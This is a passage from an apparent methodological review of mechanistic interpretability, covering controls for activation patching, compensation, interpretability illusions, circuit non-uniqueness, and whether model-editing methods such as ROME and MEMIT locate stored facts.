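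The first control is to intervene on random components of the same number and kind as the chosen ones. They should come from the same layers, since early layers often have large effects on everything. Intervening on Li and colleagues' chosen sets of 1 to 12 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect, depending on how they ordered the symbols. For each run, they also drew 120 random sets matched by size and layer, which removed between 2% and 7% on average. If the chosen set were just another random draw, it would have a 1 in 121 chance of removing more of the effect than all 120 random sets.

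Comparing components only with each other is a weaker test. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. This is a reasonable alternative to judging a plot by eye, but it will usually flag some heads. If the effects of GPT-2's 144 heads were normally distributed noise, about six or seven would pass.

Researchers can check whether a component is specific to the behaviour under study by also testing it on unrelated behaviours. In GPT-2, the first MLP block strongly affects the output on any task, so Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects they found in the first three layers. A researcher who claims that a block helps to recall the locations of landmarks should also measure how ablating it affects performance on grammar, arithmetic and other kinds of fact. If performance falls as much on all of these as it does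 on landmarks, the block matters but has no special connection with landmarks.

The final test also needs prompts that were not used to choose the components. The largest of several hundred measured effects is probably an overestimate, because it ranked first partly by chance, and new prompts remove that bias. Li and colleagues chose heads using counts of 50 and 150, then tested them on three other pairs of counts, where the sets still removed between 61% and 84% of the effect on average. They also tested eight heads, chosen using only symbols, on a different task, in which the model reads sixteen short reports and says whether more of them support one state than another. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, against 0.8 for matched random sets. The heads evidently matter for more than symbols, but other heads could still contribute substantially to accuracy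 on this task.

A confidence interval shows how far the average might change with a different sample of prompts. Suppose a patch lowers the logit difference by 0.80 on average over 200 landmarks, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error is $2.0/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.14$, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.08. Running the same prompts again adds no information, and rewording a question about the same landmark adds little. If each landmark appears in five wordings, the effective sample size is closer to 200 than to 1,000. Li and colleagues give no such interval for three of their four symbol orderings, because each count in those orderings produces only one possible prompt.

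### Fixing the analysis in advance

There are many reasonable ways to set up a patching experiment, so a researcher who tries several and reports the best result can make a weak effect look strong without being dishonest. Heimersheim and Nanda separate exploratory patching, which searches for components, from confirmatory patching, which tests a finished hypothesis. The search can be flexible, but before the confirmatory test the researcher should write down the prompts, the components and positions, the replacement value, the direction of patching, the main output measure and the order of averaging.

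The central part of such a plan can follow the format Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use for a hypothesis, which consists of a graph of the network, a measure of how far two outputs differ, a list of the parts or routes that matter, and a distribution of prompt pairs. Anyone with those four items can run the same test. The plan should also specify what result would count against the claim, for example a drop in the logit difference no larger than the drop from 95% of the random sets. If the claim is that a component is needed on every prompt, the plan should include a limit for the worst cases as well as the average.

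## Ways an intervention result misleads, and the check for each

Even a well-designed intervention can produce a false positive, where a component appears to have a role that it does not normally have, or a false negative, where a role that it does have goes undetected. Compensation by other components causes false negatives, while dormant pathways and general damage cause false positives. Either error can occur when the intervention creates unnatural activations, or when the circuit identified is only one of several that fit the results.

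### Compensation

Suppose component A writes 2 on the output direction. A later component B reads A's output, a, and writes max(0, 2 − a) on the same direction, making up any shortfall below 2. In a normal run, A supplies the whole output.

| Run | A writes | B writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A ablated, B free to respond | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B ablated | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A ablated, B frozen at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
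| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who runs only those two tests will conclude that neither component matters. B is inactive in the normal run, unlike in the OR arrangement described earlier, where both components are active from the start. B also has a direct attribution score of 0, so a researcher can't tell from the normal run that it could replace A.

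*Interpretability in the Wild* found components like B in GPT-2's circuit for the indirect object task. These "backup name movers" do much the same job as the name mover heads when those heads are missing. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers, which they called the Hydra effect, and used it to explain the gap between direct and total effects described earlier.

The sign to look for is a total effect much smaller than the direct effect. For a late component, a rough measure of compensation is

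$$1 - \frac{TE}{DE}$$

This measure of compensation is 1 for A, which has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of 0. It is about two thirds for the late attention block in the opening example, which had a direct effect of −1.5 and a total effect of −0.5. The measure doesn't work for early components because they act mainly through later ones, so their total effect mixes compensation with the ordinary use of their output.

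Some apparent compensation comes from the final normalisation, with no backup component involved. Suppose components A and X each write 2 on the output direction, and Y writes 3 at right angles to it. The stream has length 5, and dividing by that length gives an output of 4/5, or 0.8. Without A, the length is only about 3.6, so the output is 2/3.6, or about 0.55. If the divisor had stayed at 5, the output would have been 0.4, so dividing by the smaller number restored nearly 40% of the loss.

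To detect compensation, a researcher can repeat the ablation with all later components and the normalisation scale frozen. Comparing each later component's output before and after the unfrozen ablation shows which ones responded. Ablating those together with the original component tests whether they were compensating for it. Testing all pairs instead would take 10,296 runs per prompt for GPT-2's 144 heads. A joint ablation shows that the behaviour needs at least one of the ablated components, but the frozen run shows that the original component was contributing to it.

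### Activations unlike any the model produces

Freezing B at 0 while A is also 0 puts the toy network in a state it never reaches by itself. Many interventions do this, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when it matters.

Combining two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a component's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such points unless the natural region is a box aligned with the axes.

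Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes of activation, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in activation space along which swapping values has a desired effect. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. They don't think this invalidates the methods.

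Some departures are harmless. If a matrix $W$ is all that reads an activation $h$, and $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and adding $v$ makes no difference to anything later. A departure may also be harmless if later layers respond only to a value's sign and the intervention leaves the sign alone. Whether it is harmless depends on the claim, though, since a change with no effect on the final answer can still alter the intermediate layer that someone is trying to describe.

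To illustrate a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network with three ReLU units. The sum of the units is the score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural vectors. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to the class-B vectors to test whether the network then classifies them as class A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
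|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, vector 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, vector 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either vector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, vector 1, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, vector 2, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network assigns both shifted vectors to class A, so the experiment looks successful, but vector 1 reaches class A only through unit 3, which no natural vector activates. The result for vector 1 is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

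The same hidden activity can change the answer in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 and a value supplied by the context both push towards a third class, C. The patched vector gives class A, as expected, when the context value is below 0.75, but it gives class C above 0.75. The unpatched vectors give class C only when the context value is above 1.25. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

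Unnatural activations can also hide a component's real role. In Zhang and Nanda's comparison, the heads that guide the name movers looked much less important after random noise than after a clean replacement of the names.

The problem may not show in the model's behaviour, so the researcher has to check its activations. The researcher can measure how far patched activations lie from natural ones of the intended class, using the distance between natural samples as a baseline. It also helps to list the later units that go outside their natural range, and to repeat the patch in varied contexts and with smaller changes. The size of the change is an obvious thing to check, since Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

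They also suggest moving a patched vector to the nearest point in the region between natural vectors. In their example this cancels the switch to class A, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural activation caused the switch. That seems too strong, because both shifted vectors move to the midpoint of the two natural class-A vectors, which has a score of 0. A mixture of two class-A vectors therefore isn't class A in this network. The list of active units is better evidence here.

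Another remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while DAS searches for its directions. On synthetic data, this cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't rule it out.

### Dormant pathways in subspace patching

Patching a single direction within a component has a special problem. For a unit vector $v$, the method replaces the part of an activation $h$ that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of an activation $h'$ from another run:

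$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that intervening on $v$ can change the output as though some property of the input had changed, even when $v$ does not represent that property.

The paper's simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units, with activations $(x, 0, x)$. The output is the third unit's activation plus twice the second's. The first unit is disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

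We now patch from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which excludes the third unit. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same output that patching the third unit would give. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because of the disconnected unit, but the patch adds part of that difference to the dormant unit and so activates it.

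A little algebra shows why the output can't distinguish the two explanations. Write the hidden activations as $x w_1$ and the output as $w_2^\top h$, with $w_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ and $w_2 = (0, 2, 1)$. Patching from input $x'$ changes the output by

$$(v^\top w_1)(v^\top w_2)(x' - x)$$

The patch therefore works perfectly for any direction whose two products multiply to 1. These products are 1 and 1 for the third unit, and $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $2/\sqrt{2}$ for the misleading direction.

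Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2, on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP block and once in the residual stream after layer 8. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. In the table, a fall of 100% means the patch removes the model's average preference for the correct name.

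| What they patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

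Patching the direction in the MLP has a substantial effect, but removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, has a slight opposite effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

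This illusion can easily arise in MLP blocks. The hidden layer here has 3,072 units and the block's output has 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They also found misleading directions for facts, including ones that change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome".

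A researcher can expose the illusion by removing the disconnected part of the direction, patching again, and comparing the result with that of patching the whole component. If projections onto the disconnected part separate the two kinds of prompt much better than projections onto the connected part do, the effect probably depends on a dormant pathway. Searching in the residual stream also helps, because every update to a position passes through it, but the disconnected part is harder to identify there. Makelov and colleagues had to define the connected part as the 192 dimensions that the name movers' queries read.

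Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so the test would reject explanations its proposers accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

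The toy network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can make the misleading direction play the role of the faithful one, so the labels "misleading" and "faithful" depend on the choice of coordinates. They reply that a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. This reply is a good one if the claim is about the MLP block.

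The dispute also depends on what the direction is for. Wu and colleagues have pointed out that a direction found by DAS can still predict and control behaviour. A dormant pathway may be enough for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but claiming that the model normally uses the direction requires the extra tests.

### General damage mistaken for a specific role

A component can matter to a task because it matters to every task. Comparing it with random components doesn't catch this, since intervening on such a component will easily do more damage than intervening on a random one.

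Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task and school science questions. For each task, they listed the top 10% of components by attribution score on each of 1,000 examples, and defined the circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the lists. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

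Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B. The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

They also measured consistency, the share of each example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. The table gives the median consistency and the average gap in percentage points for each of the two attribution methods they used.

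| Size of component | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, and on most tasks ablating them did more damage than ablating matched random sets. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but very few neurons recurred across examples, so these circuits are poor descriptions of a task as a whole. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

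Li and Subramani also excluded the shared components, ablating only those that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. This still generally damaged other tasks at least as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

The gap for heads and MLP blocks partly reflects how drastic the ablation was. Gemma-2-2B has 234 of these components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. Ablating a tenth of the components removes about 23, and MLP blocks made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. The ablation therefore zeroes most of the model's MLP blocks, which would ruin almost any task. If accuracy falls to nearly nothing whichever circuit the researcher removes, the gap will be close to zero even if the circuits have some specialised parts. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used average activations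 instead of zeros, but smaller ablations would be a better test.

An ablation that causes general damage has a large effect on the task of interest and similar effects on other tasks. To check for this, a researcher can run the same ablation on unrelated tasks, and can also ablate those tasks' circuits and measure the damage to the original task. Closely related tasks are less useful as controls. Earlier researchers found that 78% of the heads in one model's indirect object circuit also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and interpreted this as a sign of a shared algorithm. That may be right, but Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so shared components may be ones that all tasks need.

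### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even when a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass them too. Joshi and colleagues describe evidence from ablating a circuit as "not yet a unique localisation". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many explanations can fit by training networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

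One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. When each possible circuit was run as a separate network, with everything else removed, 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the test data. On average, each of these circuits had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". The researchers tried two, and both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions. In total, there were 159 ways to locate the two algorithms in the network.

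The counts somewhat overstate the problem, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit can produce another working circuit, so many of the 85 may differ only trivially. But when two different algorithms pass the same causal test, the test has failed to identify the mechanism. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. These results come from tiny networks, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model to see whether the same holds.

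Researchers can measure how much a circuit found in a language model changes when they repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. They resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement (the bootstrap) and found a circuit each time. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections that appear in either, was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

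Part of the variation across prompts comes from the effects themselves. When each connection in GPT-2 was patched on each prompt without approximation, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the average. A ranking of connections based on a modest number of prompts can therefore change if different prompts are used.

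Changing the method had even larger effects. One comparison covered seven ways of scoring and selecting connections for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six of the resulting circuits looked equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 19–20% of prompts, but their overlap with a typical circuit from the same comparison ranged from 0.09 to 1. The results for the indirect object task are weaker evidence of instability. Those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and it is not surprising that circuits which fail to reproduce the behaviour also differ from each other.

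*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* separates instability from non-uniqueness. Instability may come from too few prompts or a poor approximation, and better data can reduce it. Non-uniqueness means that several circuits truly fit equally well, so more data will not narrow them to one. A researcher can add prompts to see whether the circuits converge, and can also exclude some of the components already found and search again. If the second circuit works as well as the first, the first should not be called "the" circuit for the behaviour.

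An unstable circuit can include a borderline connection by chance (a false positive) or omit an important one (a false negative). Bootstrapping the prompts reveals both errors. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. Reports should also include how often each connection appears, since a circuit can have a stable core while its other connections vary. These checks all apply to one trained model, so a claim about an architecture in general would also need tests on models trained from different random seeds.

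### Why a null ablation does not show that a component is unused

Li and Subramani found that ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect object task left accuracy unchanged, even though the neurons had high attribution scores on at least half the examples. The scores may have been wrong, with attention heads doing nearly all the computation for the task. Other components may have compensated for the ablated neurons, or the logit difference may have fallen on many prompts without going below zero. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

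An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects. If an ablation raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is zero even though the component matters on every prompt. An estimate of zero with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 0.9 is also consistent with a large average effect, whereas an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 rules one out for that kind of ablation and prompt.

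Compensation also affects one of the checks for dormant pathways. When Makelov and colleagues patched the whole MLP activation and found almost no effect, they took it as a sign that the block plays little part in the task, but compensation could have produced a similar result. Their case is convincing mainly because removing the disconnected part of the direction also removed most of the direction's effect.

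To argue that a component is unused, a researcher should check whether ablating it changes later components, as well as the model's output. If no later component changes on any prompt and the ablation has no direct effect on the model's output, the component made no difference in that experiment. If later components change but the model's output stays the same, they were using the component's output and something made up for its loss. Either result holds only for the replacement value used in the ablation.

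## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

Ablation and patching change activations, so they do not show which weights hold a fact. Many researchers have tried to find out by editing the weights. They locate a component that seems important for recalling which city the Space Needle is in, change its weights so that the model answers "Paris", and check that the model still places the Colosseum in Rome. They then conclude that the component stored the old answer.

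The conclusion that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored is a claim about what the weights held before the edit. It assumes that the same edit would have failed, or at least worked less well, elsewhere in the network. Nobody can tell whether that is true without comparing edits at different locations.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made an early version of the argument in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. Their prompts were sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ____." They hypothesized that MLP blocks store facts and that a few "knowledge neurons" express each one. To find these neurons, they applied integrated gradients to one neuron at a time, with zero as the baseline and the probability of the right answer as the output.

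"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected the neurons whose attribution score on a prompt was at least 20% of the maximum, then kept only those shared by most rewordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact out of 36,864, most of them in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

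Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to a comparison set of neurons, chosen only for high activation, changed the probability by less than 2% either way. The suppression test largely repeats the selection step, because a neuron's integrated gradient already estimates the effect of setting it to zero when only that neuron moves.

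Dai and colleagues also edited the weights. In the key-value interpretation of MLP blocks, each neuron has its own value vector. The researchers subtracted the word embedding of the old answer from the value vectors of about four neurons and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they made the same edit to random neurons.

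Random neurons are a weak control here. A value vector affects the output only when its neuron is active, and a random neuron is usually close to inactive on a given prompt, so writing a new answer into its value vector has little effect. But an active neuron will push the output towards "Paris" if a large multiple of the embedding for "Paris" is written into its value vector, whatever the vector contained before. Neurons that were just as active but had low attribution scores would have been a fairer comparison. Dai and colleagues had such a set, chosen for high activation, but they report no weight edits on it.

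### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), makes a small change to a whole matrix rather than large changes to a few neurons. It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory that converts a key vector $k$ into a value vector $Wk$. To change the model's answer for the Space Needle's city to Paris, the researcher needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

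The key $k_*$ is the activation that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle". Gradient descent finds the value $v_*$. It searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The edit then makes the matrix return $v_*$ for that key:

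$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the update uses it to limit how much the outputs for those keys change. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and leaves $\hat W k_* = v_*$.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to edit into a model. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if neither is the top prediction. "Neighbours" are similar subjects for which the old answer is still correct.

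| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred on paraphrases | Neighbours still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures. Editing knowledge neurons barely worked on this model, although the cause could be the edit as much as the location.

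MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, extends ROME to batches of facts about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. It spreads each change over several MLP layers chosen by causal tracing. In the notation of *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), with the new keys as the columns of $K$ and the target values as the columns of $M$, the change to each layer's matrix is

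$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts the best compromise between new facts and old ones. For a single fact with key $k$ and target value $m$, the compromise has a simple form. Writing $q = k^\top C^{-1} k$, the edited layer returns

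$$Wk + \frac{q}{1+q}\,(m - Wk)$$

If $q$ is 4, the edit closes 80% of the gap between the old value and the new one.

Meng and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens, which is better evidence than a single successful edit. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Causal tracing had identified roughly the same places, and they took this match as confirmation that the middle MLP blocks store facts. They wrote that they had an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". In the same paper, they conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If that is right, an edit to layer 18 should succeed whether training put the old fact in layer 18 or in layer 14.

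### How an edit can succeed where nothing was stored

The ROME formula works for any matrix $W$, including one that contains no information about the subject. Suppose layer B of a toy network adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" when the subject is the Space Needle, and layer A adds nothing. In layer A, the Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the Colosseum has the key (0, 1). For simplicity, let $C$ be the identity matrix.

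A researcher edits layer A to return +6 for "Paris" when it receives the key (1, 0). The logits for the Space Needle are now 4 for "Seattle" and 6 for "Paris", so the model answers "Paris". Any paraphrase that produces the same key gets the new answer too. The Colosseum's key has a dot product of zero with the edited key, so its answer stays the same.

This edit would pass all three tests in the table, even though layer A held nothing about the Space Needle beforehand and layer B still holds the old fact. The edit works because layer A receives a vector that identifies the subject and its output can affect the answer. Many layers in a real model probably meet both conditions.

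### Tracing effects and edit success

Averages over many facts can make tracing and editing seem to agree when they disagree about individual facts. Hase and colleagues therefore compared them fact by fact, on the 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they traced windows of five MLP layers and took the largest effect across tokens as that layer's tracing effect. They then edited the model with ROME at nine of its 28 layers, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

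$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

An edit that raises the probability of the new answer from 2% to 51% has a score of 0.5. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, and editing works best at that place, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

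Hase and colleagues also tested how well the edited layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score across all facts and layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

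Replacing an old fact with a new one might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so they tried four other kinds. The table uses their example, the Autonomous University of Madrid, which the model places in Spain. The last column gives the most that tracing added for any of four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer (ROME) | Most that tracing added |
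|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 85.7% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Produce "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 42.2% | 3.2 points |

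Fact Forcing is the partial exception. It resembles causal tracing most closely, since both start from a noised subject and try to restore the right answer. For Fact Forcing, tracing added about 3 points with fine-tuning, a statistically significant but small improvement, and only 0.3 points with ROME. Even here, a researcher would do better to ignore tracing and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

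Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the rest. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation among those layers for tracing to predict. Scores on paraphrases left more room for tracing to improve the prediction. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success there, but tracing still added very little, 2.4 points.

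The near-perfect scores make the inference from editing to storage harder to defend. ROME worked at eight layers spread through most of the model. If a successful edit proves storage, all eight must store the fact. Models may hold several copies, but then finding that one layer stores the fact would be much less interesting. A simpler explanation, illustrated by the toy network, is that an edit at one layer outweighs what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

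Their main interpretation is that tracing and editing answer different questions. Researchers use tracing to find which activations carry information about the fact during a run, and editing to find where changing the weights would best alter the model's output. This seems right, since a layer can carry information about the city even if its own weights didn't supply it.

But the paper often drops this distinction and describes the traced site as the place of storage. For instance, it says that many of the 652 facts "appear to be stored" outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. If tracing measures only what activations carry, it cannot establish this. The experiments show that tracing does not predict edit success, but because nobody knew where the facts were stored, they do not show that researchers can edit a fact somewhere other than where it is stored.

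### Random heads and better edits

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that making the same edit at random locations, a control borrowed from ablation studies, can mislead. The paper studies truthfulness instead of a single fact, in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

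Wang and Veitch first repeated an earlier method, inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, it calculates the difference between the average activations on true and false answers, and adds a multiple of this difference while the model generates text. Wang and Veitch compared these 16 heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The selected heads did far better on a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), while the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

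They then looked for the best possible edit at each location. Instead of calculating a direction from averages, they trained one, using pairs of true and false answers and an objective that makes the true answer more probable. If $o$ is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, before the output matrix, the edit adds the following to the residual stream:

$$(a^\top o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

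The vectors $a$ and $b_h$ are learned in training, $W_h$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$, and $S$ is the set of heads the researcher allows the edit to use. At the 16 selected heads, this edit worked about as well as training the corresponding weights for every head. But it often worked just as well at the same random heads that had failed before, which weakens the evidence for localisation.

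The first control was misleading because the method for choosing the heads and the method for editing them used the same information. A head with an inaccurate probe has true and false activations that are hard to tell apart, so the average difference between them is mostly noise, and adding it does little for truthfulness. The random heads therefore received poor edits, and the comparison could not show how well a good edit would work at those heads.

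The selected heads distinguish true answers from false ones better than random heads do, so I think the first result has some value as evidence about what the heads carry.

 

Wang and Veitch also report that the selected heads had a slight advantage when the model had to choose between fixed answers rather than write new ones. But this result does not show that truthfulness depends on those heads, or that someone could monitor it by watching only them.

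Sixteen heads might give the edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried single heads. Of 24 heads drawn at random, 5 allowed an edit as effective as training the whole set, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe. If the same proportion held throughout the model, about 200 heads would allow such an edit. These edits are less local than they sound, though, because as Wang and Veitch describe the method, the single-head restriction applies only to $b$, which determines what the edit writes. The vector $a$ can still read from all 32 heads in the layer. A random head may work because the edit takes its information from other heads and uses this one only to write the result. That weakens the claim about single heads, but it also makes a successful edit even weaker evidence of where the information was.

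### Editing grammar with the same tools

If locating and editing reveals stored facts, it should give a different result for something that is not a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They used Dai and colleagues' attribution method to search BERT for the neurons behind the right choice between sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses".

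They found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pair with "these" or "those", and never for pairs with "this" or "that". When they set it to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" also became less probable, although the search had not included them. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical number was about as localised as facts, and in the same top layers.

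But suppressing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. The rest of the network still produced the correct grammar, so it would be odd to say that two neurons store the rule. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is correct with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. They also cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new fact in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

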